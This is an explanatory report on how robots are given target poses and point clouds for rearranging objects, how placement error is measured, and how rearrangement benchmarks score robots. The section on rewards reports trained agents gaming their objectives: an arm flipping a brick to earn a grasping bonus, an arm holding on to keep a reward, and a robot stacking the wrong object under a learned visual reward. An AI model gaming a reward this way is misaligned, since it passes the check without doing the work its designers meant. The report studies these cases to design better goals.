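# Target poses and target point clouds as goals for robots that rearrange objects

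## What does it mean to give a robot a target pose or point cloud?

In robotics, rearrangement means moving the objects in a scene from a starting arrangement to a specified one, as in laying a table or loading a dishwasher. The robot needs a description of the finished arrangement. This can be a sentence, a photograph, or a geometric goal, which gives numbers for where each object should end up. This report focuses on two kinds of geometric goal, the target pose and the target point cloud.

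Take a robot arm fixed to a table, and a mug somewhere within its reach. Someone wants the mug to stand upright, 30 cm in front of the arm's base and 10 cm to the left, with its handle pointing left. There are three ways to write this down:

- As a **target position**, the goal is three numbers for the centre of the mug's base: (0.3, 0.1, 0) metres. The handle may point anywhere.
- As a **target pose**, it is the same position plus an orientation: the mug turned 90 degrees about the vertical, which brings the handle round to the left.
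- As a **target point cloud**, it is a long list of 3D points, perhaps a thousand of them, marking where the mug's surface should be once the mug is in place.

### Poses and transforms

These numbers only have meaning relative to a frame, which is an origin with three perpendicular axes. Tedrake (2020) stresses this in *Robotic Manipulation*, his MIT course notes, because an object's position is always measured from somewhere else. In his convention, the room's frame has x pointing forward, y to the left and z up. The mug has its own frame, which moves with it. The origin of that frame might be at the centre of the mug's base, with the x-axis pointing out through the handle. The mug's pose is the position and orientation of its frame, measured from the room's frame.

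*Rigid-Body Motions* (Lynch and Park, 2024) explains that a rigid object's pose takes at least six numbers, three for position and three for orientation. Software often stores more than six. Roll, pitch and yaw fail as a description of orientation when the pitch reaches 90 degrees, because roll and yaw then become the same motion, so programs tend to use four numbers (a quaternion) or a 3×3 rotation matrix.

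A rigid transform is a rotation followed by a shift. Hao Su Lab's *L11 6D Pose Estimation*, a set of lecture slides, writes it as

T(p) = Rp + t

where p is a point, R the rotation and t the shift. The set of all such transforms in three dimensions is called SE(3). Now put a point on the mug's handle at (0.05, 0, 0.04) in the mug's own frame, 5 cm out from the axis and 4 cm up. A turn of 90 degrees about the vertical sends any point (x, y, z) to (−y, x, z), so the handle point goes to (0, 0.05, 0.04). Adding the shift (0.3, 0.1, 0) gives (0.3, 0.15, 0.04). The handle ends up 5 cm to the left of the mug's centre, as requested. The order matters: with the shift first and the turn second, the same point would land at (−0.1, 0.35, 0.04), behind the robot's base.

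A pose and a transform are the same mathematical object used in two ways, which is why Tedrake calls a transform the "verb form" of a pose. If X is the mug's current pose and X* is its target pose, the motion from X to X* is X*X⁻¹. He describes the goal of pick and place as making X equal X*.

### Between a pose and a cloud

A depth camera records, for each pixel, the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. A program can use the lens parameters to turn those distances into 3D points, and the camera's pose to move the points into the room's frame. The result is a point cloud. Applying the transform above to every point on the mug gives the target point cloud.

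In *Execution-Aware Pre-Execution Ranking for Grasp-Conditioned Robotic Placement*, Liu, Patamia and colleagues (2026) copy the points a camera captures on an object, place the copy at the requested pose and add it to the scene. They label each point as fixed surroundings, an obstacle, the object in its current pose, or the object in its target pose. Their system therefore receives the goal both as a pose and as the space the object would fill.

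Recovering a pose from a target cloud depends on correspondence, which means knowing which point of the current cloud matches which point of the target cloud. If the target cloud was made by moving the current points, the correspondence is already known, since point 17 in one list is point 17 in the other. It is not known in advance if the target cloud comes from a separate scan.

When the matches are known, recovering the pose is a solved problem. Tedrake sets it up as a search for the R and t that minimise

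Σ‖Rmᵢ + t − sᵢ‖²

where each point mᵢ on the object matches a point sᵢ in the target. First subtract each cloud's average from its points, which removes the shift from the problem. Next add up the products (sᵢ − s̄)(mᵢ − m̄)ᵀ into a single 3×3 matrix, where s̄ and m̄ are the two averages. A standard factorisation of that matrix, the singular value decomposition, yields the best rotation, with a sign correction to exclude mirror images. The shift is then t = s̄ − Rm̄. When the matches are unknown, a common method is to guess a pose, pair each scanned point with the nearest point of the object, solve as above and repeat. This is the iterative closest point algorithm, and from a poor first guess it can settle on a wrong answer.

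Specifying a pose takes far fewer than a thousand points. One matched point fixes a position. Two fix a position and the direction of an axis, so a mug with targets for the centres of its base and rim must stand upright but can still turn about its axis. Three or more points that do not lie on one line fix both position and orientation, and Manuelli, Gao and colleagues (2019) note in *kPAM* that such a goal is equivalent to a target pose.

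A target pose and a target point cloud are equivalent if the object is rigid and we know which points in its current and target clouds match. Without those matches, a cloud can contain less information than a pose. A plain can's cloud looks the same however the can is rotated about its axis, and a mug's cloud is similarly ambiguous if the handle was hidden from the camera. A gap in the cloud is also ambiguous, because it may be empty space or a surface the camera couldn't see. A depth image shows that the straight line from the camera to each surface point is empty, but a bare list of points doesn't include that information.

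### A formal definition for whole scenes

One mug is a small case. Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, give a definition that covers a scene with any number of objects. Each rigid part i has a pose in SE(3), and the state of the scene is all of these poses together:

S = S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, with every Sᵢ = SE(3)

The pose of a rigid object takes six numbers, three for position and three for orientation, so the state of a mug, a saucer and a spoon takes 18. A cupboard has at least two parts, the body and the door, and giving each its own pose allows impossible states in which the door is detached from its hinges. The state doesn't include speeds, masses or friction.

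A task has a starting state s₀ and a set of acceptable end states S*, which may be very large. One convenient way to define S* is by a list of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. The experimenter uses S* for scoring and never shows it to the robot. The robot instead receives a goal specification g = φ(s₀, S*), where φ is whatever procedure turns the starting state and acceptable end states into instructions. The robot must bring the scene from s₀ to any state in S* using only g and its own sensor readings.

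This is useful because it separates what the user would accept (S*) from what the robot is told (g). The step φ from S* to g can add or lose detail.

When the goal g is geometric, Batra and colleagues call it a GeometricGoal. It describes how each object to be moved should change between the start and the end, and it can leave out the rest of the scene. It can have several levels of detail, the coarsest being the object's centre of mass. This is only three numbers, and an upside-down mug can match them about as well as an upright one. A bounding box, the smallest box that encloses the object, gives more information but doesn't determine which way the handle points. The mug can fill the same box with its handle to the left or right if its body shifts slightly. The full pose resolves this ambiguity because it includes the object's orientation. Their other goal types are ImageGoal (pictures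 of the end state), LanguageGoal (a description in words), ExperienceGoal (time spent in the scene while it is in the desired state) and PredicateGoal (conditions such as "plate 1 is on table 1").

The test tasks published with the definition use different levels. A house-cleaning task gives only the desired centre of mass of each object. A grocery task gives seven objects one shared target, the volume above a shelf, and lets the robot work out how to fit them. A table-organising task, taken from a robot competition, compares full poses. *OCRTOC* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2021), the paper on the competition, defends this stricter demand with the example of a dinner table. A robot that puts down every piece of cutlery without regard to its final pose has not laid the table. The paper also observes that one target arrangement can be written as a list of poses, as point clouds or as reference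 images from which a program extracts the poses.

### Room coordinates or another object's coordinates

So far the mug's target has been fixed relative to the room, but many everyday goals are fixed relative to something else. Suppose the mug belongs on a saucer that is 2 cm high and centred at (0.3, 0.1, 0). The mug's target position in room coordinates is then (0.3, 0.1, 0.02). If someone slides the saucer 15 cm further away, a robot that still uses those coordinates will move the mug to its target position but release it 2 cm above the bare table instead of on the saucer.

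A relative target avoids this by storing the mug's pose relative to the saucer. The robot finds the saucer, combines its pose with the stored one and gets a new target at (0.45, 0.1, 0.02). *TAX-Pose* (Pan, Okorn and colleagues, 2022) defines such tasks by which changes keep a placement correct. If a mug at pose A* and a rack at pose B* make a correct placement, then so do a mug at TA* and a rack at TB*, for any rigid transform T. The mug stays on the rack when both move together, so only the mug's pose relative to the rack, B⁻¹A, has to be right.

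Relative targets are not always needed. Batra and colleagues point out that room coordinates are often enough in a simulator with few objects. For example, if a cup has to end up a few millimetres above the tabletop, standing it on the saucer may be the only way to get it there. This reasoning works for scoring a simulation in which the saucer has its own fixed target, but not for a kitchen where the saucer may be anywhere.

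A relative target also doesn't suit every part of a pose. If the saucer turns by 90 degrees as it slides, a fully relative target turns the mug with it, and the handle no longer points left. A round saucer has no meaningful heading anyway. The user probably wants the mug's position measured from the saucer and its handle direction measured from the room (or from the person who will drink), and a single relative pose cannot specify both. For cases like the cup and saucer, Batra and colleagues propose separate conditions on pairs of objects, each with its own threshold.

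### One pose out of many acceptable ones

The same problem arises when a user cares about only some of the six numbers. If the user doesn't care where the handle points, S* contains the upright mug at every possible heading, but a target pose specifies only one. If the robot places the mug perfectly except that its heading is 40 degrees off, it has missed the target pose even though the user is satisfied.

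Tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct, does not fully solve this. A single large tolerance for rotation would accept a mug facing other ways, but it would also accept one lying on its side. The goal has to let the mug turn about its upright axis without letting it tip. Manuelli and colleagues do this by placing two target points on that axis, as above, and adding a third on the handle only if the handle's direction matters.

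Another notation, the Task Space Region, comes from work by Berenson and colleagues in 2011. It gives a lower and an upper bound for each of the six numbers in a pose. *Robust and Adaptive Door Operation with a Mobile Robot* (2019) uses it to describe how a gripper may move while it opens a door. The same notation can describe a goal for a mug, with tight bounds on position, roll and pitch fixed at zero, and any turn about the vertical allowed from −180 to 180 degrees. If every lower bound equals its upper bound, the region is a single target pose.

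Bounds describe one connected region of poses, but some goals consist of several separate regions. For example, a mug may hang on any of several pegs but not in the air between them. *Learning Distributional Demonstration Spaces for Task-Specific Cross-Pose Estimation* (2024) handles this by treating multiple mug poses as correct for one rack pose. *Disentangled Point Diffusion for Precise Object Placement* (2026) does the equivalent with point clouds, using a system that learns a distribution of target clouds and draws one from it. *Planning from Point Clouds over Continuous Actions for Multi-object Rearrangement* (2025) uses the loosest form of goal, a function that takes the scene's point cloud and returns 1 if the arrangement is acceptable and 0 if not. This function can cover any set of end states, but it doesn't give the robot a placement to aim for, so a planner has to search for one.

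Pan and colleagues acknowledge that many real tasks have multiple solutions, but assume a single correct pose to keep the problem manageable. This simplification is understandable, since the arm must eventually go to one place. However, a user who supplies one pose chooses that place before anyone has checked what the arm can reach.

Simulations by Liu, Patamia and colleagues suggest how much fixing a single target pose limits a robot. For each scene, they supplied a pool of grasps and several target poses, then tested the combinations with a motion planner and a physics engine. When any of the supplied targets would do, 97.89% of the test cases contained at least one combination that worked. When the target was fixed in advance, the figure fell to 50.58%. The flexible cases had about eight times as many combinations (204.1 on average, against 25.5), which accounts for much of the difference,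 but a looser goal works by providing those extra combinations. In tests on a real arm, the team treated 12 headings for a can, 30 degrees apart, as equally good because a can looks the same from every side. With 32 grasps, that gave the robot 384 ways to meet one request.

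## How is the distance to a target measured?

After a robot puts an object down, the object has orientation R and position t, while its target pose has orientation R* and position t*. Researchers use several formulas to measure the distance between the two poses, and these formulas can give very different results for the same placement.

If a robot places a 10 cm cube with its centre exactly on target but turned 90 degrees about the vertical, the placement can count as perfect or bad, depending on the distance formula and on what is printed on the cube.

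Many of these formulas come from pose estimation, where a program estimates an object's pose from an image and the error is the difference between the estimated pose and the true one. The same formulas can score a placement by comparing the object's final pose to its target pose. On a real robot, someone has to measure the final pose, usually with a camera, so the score also includes measurement error.

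### Six measures on one cube

**Centre distance** is ‖t − t*‖, the straight-line distance between where the object's centre is and where it should be. It is 0 for the turned cube, as it is for any rotation in place.

**Rotation angle**, or geodesic distance, is the smallest single turn that takes one orientation to the other:

θ = arccos((trace(R*ᵀR) − 1) / 2)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The rotation matrix for a quarter turn about the vertical has 0, 0 and 1 on its diagonal, so its trace is 1 and θ = arccos((1 − 1)/2) = 90 degrees. The largest possible angle is 180 degrees. *Rotation-Aware Point-Cloud Embeddings for Vision-Based In-Hand Reorientation* (Dighe and Dantu, 2026) uses the equivalent formula for orientations stored as quaternions, 2 arccos|⟨q, q*⟩|. The formula takes the absolute value because q and −q describe the same orientation.

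**Intersection over union** (IoU) is the volume that the object and its target share, divided by the volume they cover together. The turned cube fills exactly the target space, so its IoU is 1, the best possible score. Batra and colleagues call IoU an elegant way to combine position and rotation in one number. But when the two volumes don't overlap, IoU is 0 whether the object is 1 cm or 1 m away. Small errors also reduce IoU much more for thin objects. A 1 mm error in height leaves a 10 cm cube with an IoU of 0.98, but a 2 mm thick placemat with only 0.33.

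**Average distance** (ADD) follows individual points on the object. As the survey *Deep Learning-Based Object Pose Estimation* (2024) defines it,

ADD = average over points x of ‖(Rx + t) − (R*x + t*)‖

Each corner of the turned cube sits where the next corner should be, one edge length from its own target, so the average distance over the eight corners is 10 cm. The average over the whole surface is only about 7.2 cm, because points near the axis move less. The result therefore depends on which points are averaged. For the OCRTOC table-organising competition, Liu and colleagues used the same rule for every object, averaging over the eight corners of an imaginary cube whose edge was the mean of the object's length, width and height.

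**ADD-S** is the variant for symmetric objects. It drops the requirement that a point be compared with itself and uses the nearest point instead:

ADD-S = average over x of min over y of ‖(Rx + t) − (R*y + t*)‖

Every corner of the turned cube coincides with some corner of the target, so ADD-S is 0.

**Chamfer distance** applies the same idea to two clouds A and B with no known matches. It averages the distance from each point of A to the nearest point of B, does the same from B to A, and adds the two:

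CD = avg over a of min over b ‖a − b‖ + avg over b of min over a ‖b − a‖

Some versions of the Chamfer distance square the distances between points. For very dense clouds of the turned cube, the Chamfer distance is close to 0. With 1,000 random points per cloud, it is roughly 8 mm even if the placement is perfect, because the nearest point in the other cloud is about 4 mm away on average in each direction.

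Unlike the quarter turn, a turn of 45 degrees leaves a plain cube on a table as far out of alignment as it can be.

| Measure | Turned 90° | Turned 45° |
|---|---|---|
| Centre distance | 0 | 0 |
| Rotation angle | 90° | 45° |
| IoU | 1 | 0.71 |
| ADD, eight corners | 10 cm | 5.4 cm |
| ADD-S, dense surface | 0 | about 0.6 cm |
| Chamfer, dense clouds | near 0 | about 1.3 cm |

If the cube is plain, the quarter turn has changed nothing and the error should be zero. ADD and the rotation angle are both wrong here, and they even give the perfect placement a larger error than the crooked one. If the object is instead a box of the same size with a brand name printed on the front, the quarter turn leaves the name facing sideways, and 90 degrees and 10 cm are the right errors. The other four measures use only shape or position, so they don't detect the mistake.

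### Which turns count as no change?

One solution is to account for the rotations that leave the object looking the same. *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (Brégier, Devernay and colleagues, 2016) does this by defining a pose as a distinguishable state of the object, so a symmetric object has a set of rigid transforms for each pose. A plain cube has 24, one for each way of setting it down in the same space, while the printed box has only one.

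The error is then the smallest one over that set. Hodaň, Sundermeyer and colleagues (2020), in *BOP Challenge 2020 on 6D Object Localization*, use a measure of this type called MSSD (maximum symmetry-aware surface distance). BOP is a long-running public benchmark for pose estimation. The formula is

MSSD = min over symmetries S of max over points x of ‖(Rx + t) − (R*Sx + t*)‖

For the quarter turn, this measure correctly gives 0 for the plain cube and 10 cm for the printed box. It uses the largest displacement rather than the average because the average depends on how the 3D model was built. A finely modelled screw thread, for example, has many points and can dominate the average.

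The same method works for angles. In *Is Image-based Object Pose Estimation Ready to Support Grasping?*, Joyce, Zhao and colleagues (2025) take the smallest rotation angle over the object's symmetries. For an object with continuous symmetry, such as a can, they measure only how far its axis has tilted.

The list of symmetries depends partly on human judgment. Hodaň and colleagues use a program to propose every rotation that brings the model back to within 15 mm of itself, or within 10% of the object's diameter if that is larger. The organisers then remove the rotations that the object's texture makes distinguishable, which they describe as a subjective decision. For a 10 cm cube the tolerance is 17 mm, so a 1 cm knob on one side wouldn't break the symmetry. That tolerance is reasonable for comparing pose-estimation programs, but not for a task where the knob has to face the user.

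ADD-S needs no such list, but it is too lenient. Brégier and colleagues point out that it does not distinguish a can from the same can upside down. Hodaň and colleagues found that it can give oddly low errors to poses that are obviously different. For example, suppose a tenth of a mug's points are on the handle, and the handle faces the wrong way, so that those points are on average 2 cm from the nearest point of the target. The points on the round body lie almost exactly on the target, so ADD-S comes out at about 2 mm. *Pose Estimation of Specific Rigid Objects* (2021) illustrates the problem with example poses that pass the usual ADD-S test.

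Pose-estimation research has mostly moved to the explicit lists. *BOP Challenge 2024 on Model-Based and Model-Free 6D Object Pose Estimation* (Nguyen, Tyree and colleagues, 2025) and *DOPER* (November 2026), a pose-estimation system, both score with MSSD. Both also use a version that measures displacement in image pixels, which matters less for placing objects because it barely changes when the error is directly towards or away from the camera.

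### What the camera cannot see

Partial views create a different problem for clouds. If a camera looks straight at the front of a perfectly placed 10 cm cube, it records one face, while the target cloud covers all six. Every recorded point lies on the target, so the half of the Chamfer distance measured from the recorded points to the target is near 0. But the target's back face is 10 cm from the nearest recorded point, and the other four hidden faces are 5 cm away on average. The Chamfer distance is therefore about 5 cm, even though the placement has no error.

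Dropping the second half of the sum fixes this problem but creates another. A flat 10 cm tile standing where the cube's front face should be would then have a distance of 0. A Chamfer distance over a whole scene can also miss a swap, because the combined cloud stays the same when two cans of the same shape change places.

Hodaň and colleagues' visible surface discrepancy (VSD) deliberately ignores hidden surfaces. A program renders the object in both poses and compares the renderings pixel by pixel. The score is the fraction of visible pixels where only one rendering shows the object, or where the two depths differ by more than a tolerance. If a mug's handle is out of sight, any heading that keeps it hidden gets the best score, zero. *Corr2Distrib* (2025) uses a benchmark with a separate set of correct poses for each image. These sets include poses that can't be told apart only because something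 blocks the view or the object is far away.

This is a reasonable way to score pose estimation, since a program can't determine what the image doesn't show, but a doubtful way to score a placement. The user may know where the handle should point, whether or not the robot can check it with its camera.

### Adding centimetres to degrees

Adding the centre distance and the rotation angle to get a single error requires a deliberate choice of how many centimetres count the same as one degree, because changing the units can reverse the ranking of two placements. Suppose one placement of an object is 5 cm off target but correctly turned, and another is in the right spot but 10 degrees off. In centimetres and degrees, the errors are 5 and 10, so the first placement ranks better. In centimetres and radians, they are 5 and 0.17, so the second ranks better.

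Brégier and colleagues write the general form as

d = √(aθ² + b‖t − t*‖²)

and say that the choice of a and b remains a rule of thumb. One sensible option, with θ in radians, sets b to 1 and a to the square of the object's radius, measured from its centre to its farthest point. The cube's radius is 8.7 cm, so each degree counts as 1.5 mm.

Measures based on points, such as ADD and MSSD, seem to avoid the choice of how to weight rotation against translation because they automatically convert rotation into a length. In effect, the object's shape sets the weight. Brégier and colleagues demonstrate this on a full-size model of the Eiffel Tower. Under their measure, a kind of average displacement over the surface, a 15-degree turn gives a distance of 9.2 m or 18.9 m, depending on the axis.

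But shape may have little to do with what the user wants. A 1 cm die that has rolled a quarter turn shows the wrong number, and its corners are 1 cm out of place. The ends of a metre-long broom that is 2 degrees off are about 1.7 cm out of place, but nobody would notice.

There is some evidence that a single number can also miss errors that matter to a robot. Joyce and colleagues put virtual objects in a simulator at their true poses and sent a gripper to wherever a pose-estimation program had located them. They tested five programs on 15 objects. Some estimates scored better than average on both MSSD and ADD or ADD-S, yet had large enough errors in angle or position to make the grasp fail. Hodaň and colleagues had recommended MSSD for robotics because, they argued, it strongly indicates the chance of a successful grasp. These results are compatible with that claim, since smaller errors did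 generally go with more successful grasps, though less reliably for complicated shapes, and a better-than-average estimate can still be poor if the average is poor. Still, the failed grasps are a good reason to report the errors in angle and position separately, alongside the single number.

### Tolerances or averages?

When angle and distance from the target are measured separately, a common rule is to accept a pose if the angle is below n degrees *and* the distance is below m centimetres. This avoids adding degrees to centimetres, although someone still has to pick n and m.

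When a scene has several objects, their scores must also be combined into one result. Suppose one robot places four objects perfectly and knocks the fifth a metre away from its target, while another leaves all five 3 cm off target. The average errors are 20 cm and 3 cm, so the second robot looks far better. But if an object counts as placed only when it is within 2 cm of its target, the first robot has completed 80% of the task and the second none of it.

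Batra and colleagues prefer the completion percentage. It allows tolerances to differ between objects, as they should, since a book may be fine anywhere on a table while a flower has to go into a narrow vase. It also prevents one badly misplaced object from dominating the score. Liu and colleagues kept the average but capped each object's error, at five times its mean dimension in the 2020 competition. For a 10 cm cube the cap is 50 cm, which would cut the first robot's average from 20 cm to 10 cm, still worse than the other robot's.

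An average error can improve through changes too small to matter to any user. A 2 cm tolerance passes an error of 1.9 cm but fails one of 2.1 cm, and it gives no credit for getting closer without passing. As a compromise, BOP applies many tolerances and averages the pass rates. For MSSD, the tolerances range from 5% to 50% of the object's diameter in steps of 5%. A 10 cm cube that is 3 cm out fails the three strictest and passes the other seven, so it scores 0.7. This score is useful for ranking programs, but the cube would still not go into a slot with 1 cm to spare.

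All these scores cover only objects that have targets. Batra and colleagues add a "do no harm" test, which sets the score to zero if the robot has disturbed the rest of the scene. In a simple version, every other object must still overlap its starting position by some minimum IoU.

### When the measure becomes a reward

So far the formula has been used only to score the result. It can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. The program can then exploit any gap in the formula. With ADD-S as the reward, an upside-down can gets the same reward as an upright one, so the program gains nothing by turning it over.

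In the best-known example, Popov, Heess and colleagues trained a simulated arm to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another (*Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, 2017). The program learned nothing when it was rewarded only for the finished stack, because random movements almost never produce one. They added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including grasping the brick, but the program learned to collect the grasping reward by flipping the brick over without grasping it.

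Popular accounts usually describe a reward for the height of the brick's underside. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes it this way, but Krakovna later clarified in the comments that the program got a fixed bonus once the underside was more than 3 cm up. This explains why the program didn't balance the brick upside down on the other one, which would have been harder and earned the same bonus.

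Popov and colleagues attribute the fault to "the wrong reference point on the brick" but don't describe in detail how they fixed it. The natural fix is to measure height from a point that flipping the brick doesn't raise. Their published reward gives 0.25 when the brick is at least 3 cm above the table, which they say is possible only when the gripper is holding it. It gives 1 for a completed stack, plus smaller amounts for getting closer at each stage. The trained arm stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

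The brick could be flipped because the goal specified only the height of one point on it. That is one number, and a pose has six. Krakovna and colleagues say a fuller goal would also require the brick's top to be above its bottom, and its bottom to line up with the top of the other brick. A target pose relative to the other brick includes both conditions.

A full pose doesn't remove every loophole, because distance and angle still have to be weighted against each other. *Exploration by Random Reward Perturbation* (2025) describes a hand-manipulation task in which the reward is minus the sum of the distance and the angle. It also has a pass-or-fail version, with separate limits of 0.01 units for distance and 0.1 radians for angle. If the unit is a metre, the summed version penalizes a 10-degree error as much as a 17 cm one, so a program could reasonably accept a worse position to correct a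 small rotation.

Dighe and Dantu use separate weights in their 2026 experiments, in which a simulated hand turns an object to a target orientation. The main terms are

w_p‖p − p_ref‖ + w_R / (θ + ε)

where p_ref is where the object should stay in the hand and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. There is also a bonus for getting θ below a tolerance. The bonus matters because the second term grows steeply near the target. Without it, a program might do better by hovering just outside the tolerance than by finishing and receiving a new, distant goal. Popov and colleagues ran into this kind of trap: at one stage their arm held on to the brick because letting go meant losing the grasping reward before the stacking reward arrived. Dighe and Dantu's hand did finish, in all 100 trials for each of four objects.

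*CriticHack* (2026) documents a robot exploiting a reward computed from images instead of poses. Training on this learned visual reward made the robot more likely to stack the wrong object. The fix was to redraw the final scene with the objects that the instruction didn't name put back, and to score that picture. In three training runs, the wrong stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. A target pose attached to a particular object would rule out this mistake, provided the robot identifies the object correctly.

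*CriticHack* also tests the simpler fix of cancelling the reward whenever an unnamed object moves. This failed on a task with drawers because even successful attempts nudged the neighbouring drawers. A "do no harm" test needs its own tolerance for movement, or it would have the same problem.

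## What do rearrangement benchmarks require, and how do robots score?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, which lets research groups compare their robots. Designers of a rearrangement benchmark must decide what the robot is told, how it picks things up, how large an error still passes, and whether disrupting the rest of the room affects the score. The five benchmarks below differ so much in these choices that their scores aren't comparable. For example, 92% is the success rate on one benchmark for picking up an object that jumps into the gripper from 15 cm away, while 18.5% is the rate on another for restoring every object in a shuffled room from memory.

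### What the robot is told

*Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) presents a simulator with a set of household tasks, in which an arm on a wheeled base moves objects around an apartment with an unfamiliar furniture layout. For each object to be moved, the robot receives only two positions, one for where the object's centre of mass is now and one for where it should end up. The robot has depth cameras but no map and no 3D models of the objects. In the easiest task it returns five objects to their places. In the next it moves two items out of an open fridge and one item in. In the hardest it takes a bowl from a closed drawer and a fruit from a closed fridge, then puts the bowl on the table and the fruit in the bowl. It has less than three minutes of simulated time for each task.

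Szot and colleagues used coordinates because they wanted an equivalent of PointNav for moving objects. PointNav is a simple navigation task that gives the robot the coordinates of its destination, and it had become a common testbed for new methods. But a list of positions can't express everything in these tasks. Setting the table also requires the robot to close the drawer and the fridge afterwards, which the target positions of a bowl and a fruit don't imply. In the team's more successful system, a separate planner that already knew which container each object was in supplied the closing steps.

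OCRTOC, the table-organising competition, specifies goals as full target poses. Batra and colleagues describe its five difficulty levels. At the lowest, the robot arranges five simple objects, such as boxes and cans, spread out on the table. At the highest, it arranges ten complicated objects that rest on one another, like a cup on a saucer, among ten more objects that have no targets. For some of the harder tasks, the organisers provide only an approximate 3D model, taken from a similar object of the same category.

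For the competition, Liu and colleagues set up identical robot stations, each with an industrial arm, a two-finger gripper and two depth cameras, one fixed and one on the wrist. Teams uploaded their software over the internet. Of the 59 teams that entered in 2020, only those that beat a baseline program in simulation went on to the real robots. There, each team's software attempted five tasks three times, and the best of the three runs counted, so the scoring rewarded peak performance over consistency.

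In the Real Robot Challenge, another 2020 competition with remotely operated hardware, a three-fingered robot moves a single cube. The easier levels specify only the cube's position, first on the table and then in the air, and the hardest level also specifies its orientation. Because the robot and the object stay the same, comparing results between levels shows fairly well how much harder it is to reach a full pose than a position.

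AI2-THOR room rearrangement differs in that the robot sees the goal instead of receiving it as numbers. In *Visual Room Rearrangement*, Weihs, Deitke and colleagues (2021) let a simulated agent (the program that controls the robot) walk through a room in its goal arrangement for up to 250 actions. They then remove the agent, change one to five objects, and send it back to restore the room. They may move an object or, for things like cupboards and fridges, change how far the door is open. The dataset, RoomR, has 6,000 of these puzzles in 120 rooms. In an easier version, the agent sees the current room and the goal room from the same viewpoint at every step. Both versions are scored by comparing geometry, but the agent has to work out the geometric goal from what it sees.

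The newest of the five, *GEOMIND* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, November 2026), also keeps the target pose from the robot. A simulated arm receives instructions in words, such as to place the cube it is holding midway between a red cube and a blue one. A program computes the target pose from the simulator's data (in one example, the point (0.42, 0.02, 0.03) metres with an angle of 0), and the scorer uses it to judge the result. Many of GeoMind's 54 task variants involve no rearrangement. Of the 26 that the paper describes in detail, 16 only require the robot to move its gripper near the right object, such as the cube that was in the middle before the row was shuffled.

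### Picking things up without touching them

Batra and colleagues describe several ways to simplify a simulated robot's hand. The most abstract is the **magic pointer**, borrowed from video games, which lets a robot pick up objects without a hand. The program picks a point in the camera image, the simulator draws a straight line from the camera through that point, and the robot picks up the first object the line hits, if it is close enough. The object then floats in front of the robot or disappears into a virtual backpack. On release, it falls or reappears in the same pose relative to the robot as when it was picked up. In their house-cleaning task, the pointer reached 1 m and the backpack held one object.

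Weihs and colleagues simplified manipulation further in their room task. Their agent has 62 pick-up commands, one per type of object. The command for a mug works if a mug is in view and within 1.5 m, and there is room to take it out. If the held object's goal pose is in view and within 1.5 m, another command makes the simulator place it there exactly. A single command also sets a cupboard door to exactly its goal angle. An agent that carries the mug to roughly the right part of the room therefore gets a perfect placement, including orientation, even if its estimate of the target pose is rough.

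Habitat 2.0 uses a more realistic option, **abstracted grasping**. The robot has to steer a simulated arm past obstacles, but once the gripper is within 15 cm of an object, a single command snaps the object into its jaws. The grasp never fails and the object never slips.

An experiment by Szot and colleagues shows how much this removes. They trained a robot without cameras to pick up objects from cluttered surfaces, using only the object's coordinates and its own joint readings. It succeeded 78% of the time in unfamiliar layouts, not far below the 86.3% of a robot with cameras and more training. The blind robot had learned to feel its way, moving slowly to keep collisions gentle. It still hit things too hard twice as often as robots that could see, and picked the wrong object three times as often. A blind robot would probably not do this well if it had to close two fingers around a mug.

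Szot and colleagues defend the shortcut by arguing that grasping an object, turning it in the hand and releasing it in a controlled way are open research problems, which should mature on fixed arms before anyone builds them into house-sized tasks. This is reasonable if the aim is to study navigation or planning. Batra and colleagues recommend the most realistic option wherever possible, and they warn that a method tested with a magic pointer isn't comparable to one tested with full physics. The shortcut is a serious limitation for testing whether a target pose is a sufficient instruction, because it removes the contact between gripper and object, where many of the difficulties arise.

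OCRTOC and the Real Robot Challenge use real hardware, so they have no such shortcut. GeoMind simulates a two-finger gripper, but the robot is already holding the object at the start of all ten placement tasks that the paper describes in detail.

### What would each rule let through?

In Habitat 2.0, an object counts as placed if its centre of mass is within 15 cm of the target, in any orientation, whereas the earlier house-cleaning task required only 1 m. In AI2-THOR, the volume shared by the object's bounding box and the target box must be at least 50% of the total volume they cover (their intersection over union), and doors must be within 20 percentage points of the target openness. GeoMind's placement tasks allow the object's centre to be 1 to 9 cm off, depending on the task, and require the final state to stay stable for one second.

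Liu and colleagues ranked the OCRTOC teams by average corner error (the version of ADD from the previous section) and broke ties in favor of the faster team. The ranking has no pass mark, although Batra and colleagues had described a plan to count the objects within a threshold.

An example with two objects shows which wrong placements these rules accept. In this example, a robot should stand a cup and a bottle upright, but it leaves them centred over the right spot and in the wrong orientation. The cup has no handle and is 8 cm wide and 10 cm tall, and the bottle is 7 cm wide and 30 cm tall. Both have their centre of mass halfway up. Each rule gives the following results.

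| Rule | Cup upside down | Cup on its side | Bottle on its side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habitat 2.0: centre within 15 cm | passes (0 cm) | passes (1 cm) | passes (11.5 cm) |
| AI2-THOR: overlap of 50% | passes (100%) | passes (67%) | fails (13%) |
| GeoMind: centre within 5 cm | passes (0 cm) | passes (1 cm) | fails (11.5 cm) |
| OCRTOC: average corner error | 12.3 cm | 8.7 cm | 16.7 cm |

Only OCRTOC's measure detects all three mistakes. However, it scores a cup on its side the same as an upright cup 8.7 cm from its target, although most people would consider the upright cup a much smaller problem if the cup were full.

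Weihs and colleagues acknowledge that two poses can match under their rule even when the orientations are completely different. They say they could easily have made the rule stricter, but the task was already hard enough. GeoMind's task descriptions list a target angle, which is always 0, but none of the published success conditions includes it.

Batra and colleagues argue that position alone is often sufficient because physics constrains the rest. A key's centre of mass can only reach the right place in a lock if the key is turned the right way, and the top block of a tower can only be at the right height if the blocks below it are stable. These arguments hold when the tolerance is a few millimetres, but not when it is 15 cm, because the key could be hanging on a hook next to the lock. The table-setting task in Habitat 2.0 has the same weakness. If the bowl is 16 cm across and the apple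 about 7.5 cm, an apple on the table right beside the bowl is around 12 cm from its target, so it counts as being in the bowl.

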